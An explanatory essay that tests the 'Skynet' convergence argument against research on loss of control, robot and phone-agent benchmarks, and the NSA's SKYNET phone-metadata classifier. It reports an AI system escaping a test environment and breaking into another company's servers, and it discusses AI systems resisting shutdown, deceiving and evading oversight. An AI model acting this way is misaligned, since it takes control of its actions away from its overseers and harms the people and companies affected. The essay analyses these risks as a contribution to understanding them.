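# Could phones, robots and recognition systems combine into a Skynet? The argument and the evidence

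## What Skynet stands for and how the argument runs

Skynet is a fictional military computer network in the *Terminator* films, a series that the director James Cameron began in 1984. In the story, the United States puts the network in charge of its strategic weapons, and the network turns them on humanity. The name has become shorthand for the worry that people will connect enough machines to a capable enough artificial intelligence (AI) system and then be unable to stop it.

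In one common version of the worry, phones, recognition systems and robots are joined under one general AI. Mobile phones carry cameras, microphones and location sensors nearly everywhere people go. Recognition systems are programs that identify people, objects, speech or patterns of behaviour from sensor data, including data from phones. Robots can move and act. A general AI is a system able to do most kinds of intellectual task, including kinds its makers never planned for. Combining these could lead to a Skynet-style outcome, in which an AI system uses physical force or infrastructure against people at catastrophic scale and people cannot regain control. The convergence argument is the chain of reasoning from the combined machines to that outcome. It has five premises and depends less on the events of the films than the name "Skynet" suggests.

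### What happens in the films, and how much of it matters

The 1984 film gives Skynet's history in a few lines of dialogue, and *Terminator 2* (1991) adds the details. A company called Cyberdyne Systems becomes the largest supplier of military computers. Its computers fly stealth bombers perfectly without crews, so Congress funds Skynet, which goes online on 4 August 1997. Humans no longer make any decisions in strategic defence. Skynet learns fast and becomes self-aware on 29 August. Its operators panic and try to shut it down. Skynet responds by launching a nuclear attack on Russia, correctly expecting Russia to fire back at the United States, and three billion people die.

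By the time Skynet is running factories and sending out Terminators, it has already won most of its war with weapons that people built and handed over for their own reasons. It has no connection to the Russian arsenal, but causes some of the killing by giving whoever runs that arsenal a reason to launch. The plot therefore depends most on authority over weapons, or more broadly on *reach*, meaning the machines, infrastructure and people that a system can cause to act. The convergence argument needs reach too, though that reach need not come from missiles.

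Rapid learning matters to the argument only because it leaves people less time to react. The argument would otherwise work as well for a system that took ten years to become capable as for one that took 25 days.

Self-awareness is trickier, because the films use the word for both consciousness and a system's knowledge of itself and its situation. The argument doesn't need consciousness. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) treats an AI system as having goals if it behaves in a sufficiently goal-directed way, whether or not anyone can establish that it is conscious. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, similarly defines the dangerous capabilities purely by a system's observable outputs and their effects. One of those capabilities is "situational awareness", the ability of a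 system to use information about itself, how people can modify it and where it is running, including whether it is in a test. A system with this sort of self-awareness would be harder to examine and harder to stop.

The argument needs a conflict, which the shutdown attempt and the retaliation supply, but it doesn't need hatred. Skynet's motive in the second film looks more like self-preservation, and even that can be a by-product of another goal. As Bengio and colleagues point out, a system with a goal its developers did not intend might resist shutdown simply to keep pursuing that goal.

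A Skynet-style outcome involves physical harm, so some physical device has to cause it. That device could be a vehicle, a pump or an ordinary weapon. The outcome doesn't require the films' humanoid robots or time travel, which are there for the story.

### "Skynet Day"

The comparison returned to the news in July 2026, after OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, disclosed that one of its AI systems had got out of a test environment and broken into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face. Kellman and Bahr (2026) reported in *James Cameron tried to warn us*, an Associated Press story, that "Skynet Day" had become shorthand for the episode. They attach the label to 22 July, the day after OpenAI's disclosure, so the date marks the public alarm and not the break-in.

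The Associated Press did not claim that the films were coming true. The same story states that the Skynet of the movies "is not at hand", and it treats the films mostly as a vocabulary that officials and the public already share. In 2016 General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, used the phrase "the Terminator conundrum" for technology that could make and execute life-or-death decisions before people had agreed on the law. Cameron himself told an interviewer in 2023 that he thought the weaponisation of AI was the biggest danger, and in a 2024 video he called the Skynet problem "an actual thing". (The reporters doubt that he meant the original film as a warning. Legend traces it to a fever dream.)

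A Japanese press review by 本田 (2026), *【海外】「スカイネット」想起させるAI暴走で課題突き付ける欧米メディア*, draws a sharper contrast with the film's Skynet, which became self-aware and took humanity for its enemy. The review says the system in the July incident had neither will nor hostility, and chose a means to its goal that people had not foreseen. A newspaper column cannot settle whether an AI system has a will, but the point about unforeseen means holds either way, because nobody had ordered an attack. The incident is therefore evidence about conflict between a system and the people running it, but not about robots or weapons, since it involved neither.

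### The control loop

A *sensor* turns something in the physical world into a signal, as cameras, microphones and thermometers do. An *actuator*, such as a motor, a valve or a weapon release, turns a signal into physical action. Something between the two has to choose the action.

A growing number of machines use an *AI model*, a computer program that takes an input and produces a prediction, a classification, some text or a robot's next movement, usually based on patterns it has learned from data. A recognition system typically contains a model that outputs a label, such as "pedestrian" or "this voice belongs to the account holder". Bengio and colleagues' glossary defines an *AI agent* as a system that carries out complex tasks, uses tools and interacts with its surroundings in pursuit of a goal, with little or no human oversight. An agent might create files, act on websites or delegate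 work to other agents.

Their glossary also defines two terms that are easy to confuse with "general AI". "General-purpose AI" covers any system that can do a wide variety of tasks, including today's chatbots. "Artificial general intelligence" is a hypothetical system that equals or beats people at all or almost all cognitive tasks. The general AI in the convergence argument must be more capable than general-purpose AI has to be, but it need not do everything artificial general intelligence could.

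Chin and colleagues draw on cybernetics, the study of feedback and regulation, to describe how sensors, decisions and actuators fit together. A *control loop* repeatedly carries out sensing, decision-making and intervention, in that order. Each round of sensing also picks up what the last intervention changed.

Their running example is a thermostat meant to keep an office within 2°C of 20°C. A thermometer measures the room's temperature, the thermostat compares it with the target, and the heating or cooling starts or stops. Chin and colleagues call the room the proximate environment, the part the system acts on. The weather outside belongs to the wider environment, which affects the room but which the thermostat can't change. A system with a complete loop can still fail. The heater may be too weak for a blizzard, and a thermostat that took one reading a year would be useless even though it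 had all three functions. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, the person rather than the thermostat is in control of the room's temperature, because the person chooses the target and uses the thermostat to reach it.

A security robot that patrols a warehouse at night runs the same kind of loop as the thermostat, but each part is more complex. Cameras and microphones sense its surroundings. Recognition software labels a moving shape as an employee, a cat or an intruder, and another program picks a response to the label. The robot carries out the response with its wheels, a floodlight, a siren and an electronic door lock. Its goal still comes from outside, from the company that bought it.

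The parts of the control loop don't have to be in one machine. Employees' phones could supply the location data, a server in another city could do the recognition, and doors and patrol machines from different manufacturers could act on the results. *Integration* here means that one system handles sensing, decision-making and physical action, or that several systems do so by acting on each other's outputs. Phones, recognition and robots keep turning up together in the Skynet comparison because they can form such a loop, even though they come from three different industries.

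The people who supervise the robot run their own loop, in which they watch the robot and act on it. *Human oversight* is their ability to notice what a system is doing, judge it, and change or stop it in time. With a *human in the loop*, a person must approve each action before it happens, so the robot requests approval to lock a door and the door locks only after the guard agrees. With a *human on the loop*, the robot acts on its own while the guard watches and may step in. This second arrangement works only if the guard's loop is fast enough. If he needs twenty seconds to read an alert and the door locks in one, he can't stop it from locking, though he can still let people out afterward.

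### Loss of control

That last clause matters because Bengio and colleagues don't count a bad outcome that people can reverse as *loss of control*. They reserve the term for scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. They set aside what they call passive loss of control, where people rely so heavily on AI for important decisions that their own control weakens without any system having undermined it.

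Chin and colleagues criticize definitions of this kind. They argue that most writers worry about losing control of the AI and say little about losing control of the things people want, such as a reliable food supply. In their view, systems far short of superhuman ability can cause people to lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it. This criticism is fair and broadens the range of risks to consider. The narrower definition is still the right one for the Skynet question, because Skynet is a machine that people cannot switch off.

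Bengio and colleagues name three conditions that would all have to hold. The first is capability, meaning that the system can undermine human control. The second is propensity, a tendency to use that ability in harmful ways, either because somebody directs it to or because its goals conflict with what people intended. The third is opportunity, which depends on where people deploy the system. An AI has more opportunity when it is deployed around critical systems such as a power grid or a financial system, when it has more channels through which to affect the world, and when it is allowed to do more without asking. A customer service chatbot and an agent with broad access to a cloud computing account might use the same model, but the agent would have far more opportunity.

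Their table lists seven relevant capabilities: agentic ability, deception, theory of mind (working out what people believe and want), situational awareness, evading oversight, persuasion, and a system's ability to copy and adapt itself. They don't claim that the list is complete, but none of its entries is physical. The loss of control these researchers have in mind is not a problem of strong, fast robots.

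In February 2026, five months before the Hugging Face breach, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems showed early signs of these capabilities, at levels too low to enable loss of control. They also reported that experts disagree about loss of control. Some think outcomes as extreme as human extinction are plausible. Others expect that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour first.

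A Skynet-style outcome requires both loss of control and catastrophic force, and either can occur without the other. A program that kept copying itself from server to server and that nobody could delete would be out of control, but it might hurt nobody if it did nothing else. A government that deliberately sent ten thousand armed drones against a city would cause a catastrophe while remaining in control of them.

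### The five premises

Stated in full, the convergence argument runs as follows.

1. **Integration.** One system, or several that act on each other's outputs, comes to run sensing, decision-making and physical action across many machines.
2. **Generality.** That system is a general AI, able to handle situations and tasks its makers did not plan for.
3. **Reach.** It can cause enough machines, infrastructure and people to act that the harm could be catastrophic.
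4. **Conflict.** It pursues something its operators do not want.
5. **Failure of correction.** People do not notice, judge and stop it in time, and cannot regain control afterwards.

The three conditions for loss of control correspond fairly well to these premises. Capability is mostly premise 2, opportunity is premises 1 and 3, and propensity is premise 4. Premise 5 has no matching condition because it is already part of the definition of loss of control.

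Each premise can be true while the next is false, as ordinary machines show. A robot vacuum cleaner is integrated on a very small scale, with a complete control loop that senses the furniture, works out a route and drives the wheels. But integration does not make it general, and a whole city of linked vacuum cleaners would still only be able to clean floors.

A phone can run an assistant that drafts contracts, explains a blood test and writes software. However general the assistant is, if it can only put words on the screen, its reach is limited to the person reading them, who can ignore it. That person can still be persuaded, which is why persuasion is on Bengio and colleagues' list. If the owner lets the assistant send payments and unlock the front door, its reach grows even though it is no more intelligent than before.

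An armed drone has the most direct kind of reach. A fleet of them may have it at catastrophic scale, especially under *common control*, where many machines depend on the same software, update channel or remote service. If the drones do what their crews intend, however, the system is not in conflict with its operators. The deaths are no less serious, but responsibility lies with whoever gave the order, and the remedy is in law and politics.

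Finally, suppose the drone's software selects a target the crew would never choose, so the system and its operators are in conflict. If a person must approve each strike, the crew refuses and premise 5 is false. If the crew are only on the loop, meaning they supervise and can intervene, the outcome depends on whether they see the mistake and can call the drone off before it fires. Even if they fail to prevent the strike, correction has not fully failed as long as they can ground the fleet that evening.

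The argument needs all five premises, so a sound objection to any one of them defeats it, and evidence for one leaves the other four to prove. News coverage tends to blur this by using "Skynet" in headlines about a robot that can run, a camera network that can pick a face out of a crowd, and an AI agent that breaks into a company, although each bears on a different premise.

The five premises are logically separate, but their probabilities are not independent. The chance that all of them hold is the chance of the first, times the chance of the second given the first, and so on, and those later chances may be higher than they would be in isolation. A more general system is probably better at evading correction, and a more useful one is likely to receive more permissions. Estimating each premise separately and multiplying the results could therefore give a number that is much too low.

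The popular version of the claim also supposes that connecting phones and robots would itself produce a general AI, so that premise 1 would cause premise 2. This is a stronger claim than supposing that somebody builds a general AI and then connects it to phones and robots. The vacuum cleaners show that connecting devices does not automatically produce a general AI, but they leave open whether it could with far richer data and a model that learns from all of it.

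## Whether joining phones, robots and recognition produces general intelligence

Several technologists of the 2010s expected phones, recognition systems and robots to merge, and saw this as good news for consumers. They included Dmitry Grishin, who co-founded the Russian internet company Mail.Ru and later ran Grishin Robotics. Business Insider's *A robot that will replace your smartphone is already in the works* sets out the reasoning. Radio, cameras, displays and integrated circuits developed separately, some from the 19th century on, until each was good enough to combine in one device. On this view, speech recognition, computer vision and mechanical engineering would mature in the same way and merge into a "universal" robot like C-3PO from *Star Wars*. Robots of the time each had only some of these abilities. SoftBank's Pepper could recognise a face and greet customers at Pizza Hut but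 couldn't wander around the neighbourhood, while Boston Dynamics' machines could climb stairs but couldn't hold a conversation.

Mass production for phones also cut the price of cameras, microphones, motion trackers and GPS receivers so far that manufacturers could put them in almost anything, according to Business Insider's *The mobile revolution is over. Get ready for the next big thing*. The article predicted that within ten years an assistant app would run dozens of devices for its owner. Inverse's *Android's Andy Rubin Says the Future of Smartphone Tech Is A.I* reported on a conference where Rubin, a co-founder of Android, said he thought one very powerful "conscious" computer might link and run all of a person's technology. He called robots "walking mobile sensors" that could learn from their surroundings, and told the audience not to worry about Skynet coming online.

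The smartphone analogy is right that joining parts creates abilities that none of the parts had. An app that summons a car needs a location sensor, a radio link and a touchscreen. But programmers still had to write the app. A general AI is supposed to handle tasks that nobody wrote an app for, and nothing in the history of the smartphone suggests that joining parts produces this ability. Business Insider's forecast listed an AI able to control all these devices as one of the ingredients still to be invented, not as a result of combining the others.

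The convergence idea can mean three things. It can mean that general intelligence appears once somebody joins enough sensors, recognisers and motors. It can mean that general intelligence needs a body, so a machine must learn to cope with the physical world before it can think well about anything else. Or it can mean that developers create general intelligence in a data centre and then install it in machines. If joining parts creates intelligence, every new connection between devices is a step towards danger, whereas if developers install it, the connections matter because of what they let an already capable system do.

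### The case for a body

Rodney Brooks made the best-known argument that intelligence needs a body. In *Peer Review*, he recalls feeling uncomfortable from the summer of 1984 on about where "the herd" was heading. Most AI programs of the period used symbols to describe the world, reasoned over that description and produced a plan. Brooks instead built robots from simple layers, each of which connected sensing directly to movement without a central model of the world. One layer kept the robot from hitting things, another made it wander, and another sent it towards places worth exploring.

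Brooks argued for this partly from evolution in *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991). Life took billions of years to get from single cells to animals that could see and move about, and very little time after that to reach language and expert knowledge. He inferred that perception and movement are the hard part, and that reasoning is fairly simple once they are in place. In his view, a program that had never dealt with the world would be manipulating symbols whose meaning only its programmers knew. Reviewers were harsh, and one called an early version "an extended, wandering complaint". The layered design nevertheless led to the Roomba, the robot vacuum cleaner, which had sold over 30 million units by the time Brooks recounted this history.

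A version of the argument appears in current robotics research. In *Towards General Embodied Intelligence*, Yuan, Huang and colleagues (2025) call language models "fundamentally disembodied" and describe a *symbol grounding problem*, in which a model that has learned only from text often struggles to turn an abstract instruction into a movement. They add that robots can navigate and handle objects but tend to rely on rigid, task-specific software. To address both weaknesses, they propose putting a language model inside the robot's control loop.

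That remedy means installing broad ability in the robot, which is roughly what the industry did. The ability came from large models that developers trained on text and images, without a body. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) gives an unusually clear example. Google's Gemini 2.0 is a *vision-language model*, which takes in images and text and produces text. It could control a robot without further training on robot movements, either by writing code for the robot to run or by following a few examples in its instructions. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) pairs a later model of this type, which does the reasoning, with a second model that moves the robot. The reasoning model kept its broad ability on academic and programming tests after its developers specialised it for the physical world.

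So Brooks seems to have been wrong about the order in which things would happen. (Phones may have helped here in a way Grishin did not have in mind, since many of the pictures and words on the internet presumably came from them.) Brooks's view of what is hard has held up much better, as the test results for robots show.

### From a camera image to a moving arm

A *vision-language-action model* takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. The robotics company Physical Intelligence released one, π0.7, in April 2026. The paper *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes the model in enough detail to follow what happens when somebody tells a robot to "put the cup on the shelf".

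1. Up to four cameras photograph the scene, including one on each wrist. The model also receives up to six earlier frames from each camera, spaced a second apart, and the positions of the robot's joints.
2. An encoder turns the images into lists of numbers, and the instruction goes through a similar conversion. Both enter a vision-language model with 4 billion *parameters*, the numbers that training adjusts. This part is Google's Gemma 3, which could already handle pictures and text before anyone attached it to a robot.
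3. Another model splits the instruction into smaller ones, such as "pick up the cup". An image generator can also draw what the cameras ought to see when that step is complete, and it makes a new drawing at least every four seconds.
4. A smaller network called the action expert starts from random numbers and refines them in five passes into 50 consecutive movement commands. On most of the company's robots, which take 50 commands a second, this is one second of motion.
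5. The robot carries out only the first 15 or 25 commands. A simple controller drives each joint towards its target position.
6. The model produces a new second of motion from fresh images. If the cup has slipped, the new commands start from where the cup is now.

This is the thermostat's control loop with a far more complicated middle. The training behind it is easier to state. Given a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of recorded robot behaviour, the developers look for the parameters $\theta$ that achieve

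$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \pi_\theta\left(a_{t:t+H} \mid o_{t-T:t},\, C_t\right)\right]$$

Here $o$ is the robot's recent observations, $C$ is the context, including the instruction, and $a$ is the sequence of actions that came next in the recording. Training makes the recorded actions as likely as possible, given the observations and context. Ai and colleagues use a method that only approximates this quantity. If a person steered the arm to set a cup on a shelf in one recording, the model becomes more likely to produce similar movements when it gets similar images and words.

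A model that learns by imitation can copy the mistakes in its recordings, and many of π0.7's recordings are bad. They include failures and runs by earlier models. Physical Intelligence labels the recordings with their speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes, so that the model can learn from a sloppy attempt without copying it. When the robot is working, its prompt always specifies quality 5 and no mistakes.

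The previous section left open whether connected devices could produce general intelligence if one model learned from all their data. Ai and colleagues trained one version of π0.7 without the 20% of its robot data that covered the widest variety of tasks, and another without a random 20%. Removing the varied data hurt performance on short tasks for which the company had collected no data much more than removing random data did. Pooling varied experience from many robots therefore makes a robot model more general.

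The pooled data added skill with objects to models that had already learned from text and images, as every version in the comparison had. People collected the recordings, labelled them and ran the training, so the result doesn't show that devices become intelligent on their own once they are connected.

### How robots cope with the unfamiliar

In Physical Intelligence's own tests of π0.7, success rates were often above 90% on tasks from the training data, and between 60% and 80% on new tasks or new pairings of task and robot. The company had recorded shirt folding mostly on small, light two-armed robots and never on a pair of much heavier industrial arms, but the model folded shirts with those arms successfully in 80% of attempts. Ten expert operators, who averaged 375 hours of experience steering robots remotely, had a success rate of 80.6% the first time they folded shirts with the same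 arms.

The robot had more trouble with an air fryer. Physical Intelligence's web page *π0.7* (2026) reports that when staff simply told the robot to load a sweet potato into one, it did only part of the job, after a few false starts. It did much better when a person talked it through each step. The company could then use those spoken steps to train the part of the system that issues instructions, so that the robot worked without a coach. Staff also searched the training data for air fryers and found two recordings of a robot closing one, along with some relevant material in a public dataset. Ai and colleagues concede that with so much data they can't say for certain which tasks are new to the model. The range of 60% to 80% may therefore overstate how well it performs on unfamiliar tasks.

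Other groups' tests of the company's earlier π0.5 model gave worse results. *MolmoB0T* (2026) reports trials in which robot arms had to pick up a named object and put it in a box or on a tray. According to *Sensorimotor Alignment* (2026), each room had ten tasks with three attempts at each, and an attempt succeeded only if the object ended up stably in or on its target. A version of π0.5 adapted to these arms succeeded in 63% of attempts in a kitchen and 10% in a bedroom. With mugs alone, it succeeded in nine of twelve attempts in the kitchen and one of twelve in the bedroom.

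The testers made only thirty attempts per room and were comparing π0.5 with their own model, MolmoBot. Still, π0.5's fall from 63% in the kitchen to 10% in the bedroom is hard to explain by chance. MolmoBot scored 70% in the kitchen and 87% in the bedroom, so the bedroom was not simply a harder room.

Changing the robot can hurt a model's performance more than changing the room. In *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation* (2026), π0.5 ran on an arm whose exact hardware differed from that in its training data. It reached the correct object in 80% of attempts with coloured cubes and 70% with novel objects, but never grasped one. The likely causes are a different gripper and a camera in a different position. A model can use what it has learned from images and words to find the right object, but closing a particular gripper around it is the kind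 of task Brooks thought was hard.

Rewording an instruction can also make a robot model fail. *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle* (2026) describes simulated trials in which researchers reworded an object's name and made the object heavier. SmolVLA's success rate fell from 71% to 12%, and the rewording alone accounted for most of the drop. π0.5's success rate fell by no more than five percentage points in the same trials, so not every model of this kind has this weakness.

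All these percentages depend heavily on who chose the tasks. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) tried to get around this by letting evaluators at seven universities choose their own tasks and rooms. Each evaluator ran two robot models one after the other from closely matched starting positions, without knowing which was which, and recorded a preference. A statistical model then turned 612 of these comparisons into a ranking, adjusting for task difficulty. This is a fairer way to compare robot models, but it can't establish that any of them is general, because one model will rank first even if all of them are poor.

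### How phone agents work

A phone agent runs a similar loop with a screen in place of a kitchen. If a user asks for an alarm at 6 p.m., the agent receives a screenshot and a text outline of the buttons and fields on it, then picks an action from a short list: tap at a given point, press and hold, swipe, type, press a key or wait. Tapping the clock icon brings up a new screen, and the agent receives a new screenshot and chooses again until it judges the task complete. *Same Tasks, Different Apps* (Tran, Koh and colleagues, 2026) used this arrangement to test whether agents had learned the tasks or only particular apps, by keeping the goal fixed and changing the app. A separate program then checked the phone for the result, such as an active alarm at the right time.

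Eleven agents succeeded on average on 38.7% of tasks in the apps of an older benchmark, AndroidWorld, and on 27.3% in new apps that served the same purposes. The average mixes strong and weak models, so the drop is more informative than the level. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, a strong model, still lost 29 percentage points on the tasks taken from AndroidWorld when the app changed. Tran and colleagues also gave some agents a list of steps in advance. This helped a little in five categories of app and hurt a little in the other five, presumably because agents still had to find controls such as the save button in an unfamiliar app.

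The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Alibaba, reports much better results. Alibaba's agent completed 92.2% of more than 400 tasks on real phones, across over 100 apps, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was only six percentage points behind. Alibaba wrote both the test and the agent, which is a reason for caution, but it had no obvious reason to inflate a rival's score. This result and the earlier one probably measure different things. Phone agents can now be good at a wide range of everyday apps, even though a model's skill in one app can still be a poor guide to its skill in another. Longer tasks also remain difficult. Alibaba's agent fully completed 13.9% of OSWorld-v2, a demanding set of computer tasks, which was the second-best result in the report's comparison.

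An agent can even operate a phone without using the screen. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) reports that Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, completed 71.8% of AndroidWorld's tasks by issuing typed commands. This counts against the idea that phones and AI grow into one another, because a model built largely for other work could operate a phone through whichever channel was available. A phone mostly gives such an agent access to apps and logged-in accounts. The camera, microphone and motion sensors, which feature prominently in the Skynet comparison, contributed nothing to the model's intelligence.

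The results on phones matter more for premise 2 than the results on robots. In the convergence argument, a general AI has to manage most kinds of *intellectual* task. Getting lost in an unfamiliar calendar app is some evidence that a system can't do this, but failing to grip a mug is not, just as a broken wrist doesn't make a person less intelligent. Neither result rules out a general AI with poor motor control.

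### What a body adds

*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) defines *embodiment gain* as the improvement in capability that comes from integrating an AI model with physical sensors and actuators. It places embodiment gain among "non-model gains", improvements that don't depend on any advance in the underlying model. The definition assumes that a capable model already exists. A camera gives that model current information about a room and a robot arm lets it change the room, but neither improves its judgement about what to do there.

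The gain also depends on how well the model fits the machine. On the unfamiliar arm, π0.5 learned to reach for things but not to pick them up. Mistakes also do more harm when a model controls a body, because it acts on them, whereas a chatbot would only give bad advice. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, point out that a vision-language-action model may misidentify an object and then produce a plausible but unsafe plan around it. They also imagine a humanoid robot that sets a full glass of milk on a tilted table because it fails to predict what will happen next.

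Rubin's remark about robots that learn from their interactions suggests a larger gain, in which a robot's experience could gradually improve the model that controls it. Goemans and colleagues discuss this separately as *continual learning*. They note that today's language models are largely static because learning new tasks this way often makes a model worse at old ones. A robot that knocks over a glass will therefore usually not improve until its developer collects the recording and trains a new version. Physical Intelligence does something close to this when it trains newer models on data from older models' runs, but this learning happens in the company's training runs and at a pace the company sets.

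The modern idea closest to the joining claim is what Goemans and colleagues call *diffusion effects*. When people deploy many AI systems that interact, the result may include a "collective capability" that nobody could predict by testing one model. But their examples are of shared failures, such as a flaw that spreads everywhere because everyone uses the same model, or a chain of failures through connected systems like financial markets. Machines can fail together in these ways without any of them becoming more intelligent. Interacting systems may still develop useful abilities that none has alone, but this would again depend on how capable each one was to begin with.

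In the convergence argument's terms, embodiment gain greatly increases a system's reach but adds very little generality. A weak model connected to a million machines would be no more general than the linked vacuum cleaners, though it could still be dangerous in the way a bad software update is.

### One agent or many services

Premise 2 also assumes that any general intelligence would be a single system. The engineer Eric Drexler questioned this in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. He argued that advanced AI might be a large collection of services, which he called *comprehensive AI services*. Each would do a bounded job, such as translating a document or designing a part, and then stop. Some would develop new services, so the collection as a whole could come to cover any task that people wanted done. The collection would then be general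 without any single agent in it needing broad goals.

The idea applies quite naturally to phones and robots. Voice recognition software can work independently of the software that steers a delivery robot. Even π0.7 uses separate models to issue instructions, generate images and produce movements. If Drexler is right, all this equipment would contain thousands of systems doing narrow tasks, and no Skynet with goals beyond its immediate task.

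The usual reply is that customers want someone else to handle the connections between thousands of narrow jobs. In an example from Alibaba's report, an airline cancels a flight. The agent reads the notification on the user's phone, searches for other flights through an online service and asks the user to approve one. It then rebooks in a phone app, moves the affected meeting on a computer and sends the new schedule to the people involved. Each step could be a separate service, but without the agent the traveller would have to connect them, so companies have good reason to sell an agent that does it.

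Drexler's defenders can answer that the agent is one more bounded service. Its task starts with a cancelled flight and ends with a new schedule, and it has a specific action for asking the user before a payment or another consequential step. This answer is good but incomplete, because Alibaba also wants the agent to propose tasks without waiting for an instruction and to keep adapting to the user's responses over a long period. An assistant that is always on, remembers its user and decides when to offer help is much less bounded than a translation service. Drexler's argument shows that people could get the benefits of general AI without building one broad agent, but it gives them no particular reason to avoid building one when it is more convenient.

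His view is a weaker objection to premise 1. A collection of services with access to phones and robots would still count as integration, because the services act on each other's outputs. Such collections can also share their most important parts. In October 2026 Physical Intelligence opened a trial service that lets customers adapt its models and run them from the cloud on their own robots. Even if those customers were competitors who never exchanged data, their robots would depend on models from the same company.

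## What linked phone data, recognition and weapons already do

Connected devices can help kill people without any of them becoming intelligent. In the American drone campaigns of the 2000s and 2010s, mobile phones supplied locations and drones carried the missiles, with nothing close to a general AI linking them.

A former drone operator for the US military's Joint Special Operations Command described to The Intercept (2014) how drone crews used phones to locate targets. A device on the drone imitated a phone tower, so the target's phone connected to it and revealed its position to within about 30 feet. The crew then watched the spot through the drone's camera and fired if they had the authority. These steps formed a control loop spread across several organisations, which the military called "find, fix, finish".

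The device located only the phone, however. "We're not going after people – we're going after their phones," the operator said. Some Taliban leaders put all their SIM cards in a bag at meetings and handed them out again at random. Other targets, unaware of the tracking, lent their phones to relatives. The operator was sure that the technology had removed terrorists and bomb-making networks and that it had also killed innocent people.

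A spokesperson for the White House's National Security Council replied that its assessments did not rest on a single piece of information. The operator agreed that a strike needed at least two sources of intelligence, but said both often came from the same agency's surveillance. In Yemen, 18 months or more could pass between gathering intelligence and carrying out a strike. That gave people time to catch mistakes, but the operator said they sometimes missed them.

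### The programme named SKYNET

Tracking a phone only works once somebody suspects its owner. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which collects electronic intelligence, also wanted software to find new suspects, and it named one such programme SKYNET. *SKYNET* (2015), a June 2012 presentation published by The Intercept, explains how the programme worked.

The NSA had the phone identifiers of seven known couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leaders, and wanted to find other phones used in similar ways. It used *metadata*, records of when and where a phone connects and to whom, not the content of calls. The search covered about 55 million identifiers that had been seen in Pakistan and had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan. That is roughly 55 million people, though anyone with several SIM cards counts more than once.

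Software reduced each phone's record to 80 features, such as how many voice calls it received in a day and how many different phone masts it used, a rough measure of travel. A *random forest* then turned the features into a score. It consists of many decision trees, each a sequence of yes-or-no questions that ends in a label. For example, the first question might be whether a phone used more than forty masts last week, the second whether it mostly received calls, and the label "courier" or "not a courier". A single tree tends to pick up coincidences in its examples, such as two couriers who both happened to travel on a Tuesday. A random forest therefore builds each tree from a different random part of the data and averages the results, so a phone that most of the trees label "courier" gets a high score.

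Analysts tested the forest by training it on six of the seven couriers and a sample of ordinary phones, then checking how highly it scored the seventh. They repeated this for each courier. Raising the cut-off score flags fewer ordinary people but misses more real couriers. At a cut-off that missed half the couriers, the forest wrongly flagged 0.18% of ordinary phones. The analysts then added training examples from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier", and the false alarm rate fell to 0.008%.

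### Why a tiny error rate still flags thousands of people

A false alarm rate of 0.008% sounds excellent, but the software applies it to 55 million phones, and 0.008% of 55 million is 4,400. Whether that is a lot depends on how many real couriers there were. The general formula for the chance that a flagged phone belongs to a courier is

$$P(\text{courier} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{(1-m)\,C}{(1-m)\,C + f\,(T-C)}$$

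where $T$ is the total number of phones, $C$ the number of real couriers, $m$ the share of couriers that the software misses and $f$ the false alarm rate. Nobody has published $C$. If it was 1,000, the software would find 500 couriers and flag 4,400 innocent people along with them, so about one flagged person in ten would be a courier.

| Assumed number of real couriers | Couriers found | Share of flagged people who are couriers, at 0.008% | The same share, at 0.18% |
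|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 1.1% | 0.05% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 10% | 0.5% |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 53% | 4.8% |

Statisticians call this the *base-rate* problem. When the target is rare, even a small error rate produces more false alarms than correct matches. With 1,000 couriers among 55 million phones, a phone picked at random would have a one in 55,000 chance of belonging to a courier. A phone flagged by the forest is over 5,000 times more likely to belong to one. The forest is therefore very useful for choosing which records an analyst should read next, but most of the phones it flags are false alarms, which makes it a terrible way to decide whom to kill.

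The 0.008% is also a rough estimate. The NSA measured it on 100,000 ordinary phones, which means about eight false alarms. The count could easily have been four or fifteen by chance alone, which would put the number of innocent people flagged anywhere from about 2,000 to over 8,000.

Patrick Ball, director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, told SC Magazine that a random forest is a good algorithm, but that the NSA's training data was insufficient and unrepresentative and its validation inadequate. Seven couriers who all worked for the same leadership may have shared habits that other couriers lacked. The extra examples don't fully solve this, because analysts kept only the phone numbers with "interesting" travel patterns, so the forest was partly trained on the analysts' idea of how a courier travels.

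Ball also said, in Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?*, that the accuracy figures would be worthless if the NSA had trained and tested the model on the same records. The NSA avoided this with the couriers by leaving each one out of the training data in turn and testing the model on that courier. The slides don't show whether it used the same ordinary phones for both training and testing. If it did, the model had already been trained to classify those phones as innocent, and its real false alarm rate would be higher than the reported one.

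### From a score to a strike

In one example on an NSA slide, the highest-scoring phone among those that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, an Al Jazeera journalist. The slide labels him a member of al-Qaeda, which he denies. He had interviewed Osama bin Laden and other militant leaders, and a reporter who does that work probably travels and contacts people much as a courier does.

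Zaidan sued the US government, arguing that his place on the SKYNET list had put him on a list of people to be killed. A judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed his claim in *Zaidan v. Trump* (2018). Zaidan had not alleged that anyone on the SKYNET list had been the target of a drone strike, and the judge called the link between the two lists speculation. The judge ruled on what Zaidan had pleaded, so the opinion doesn't establish that no link existed.

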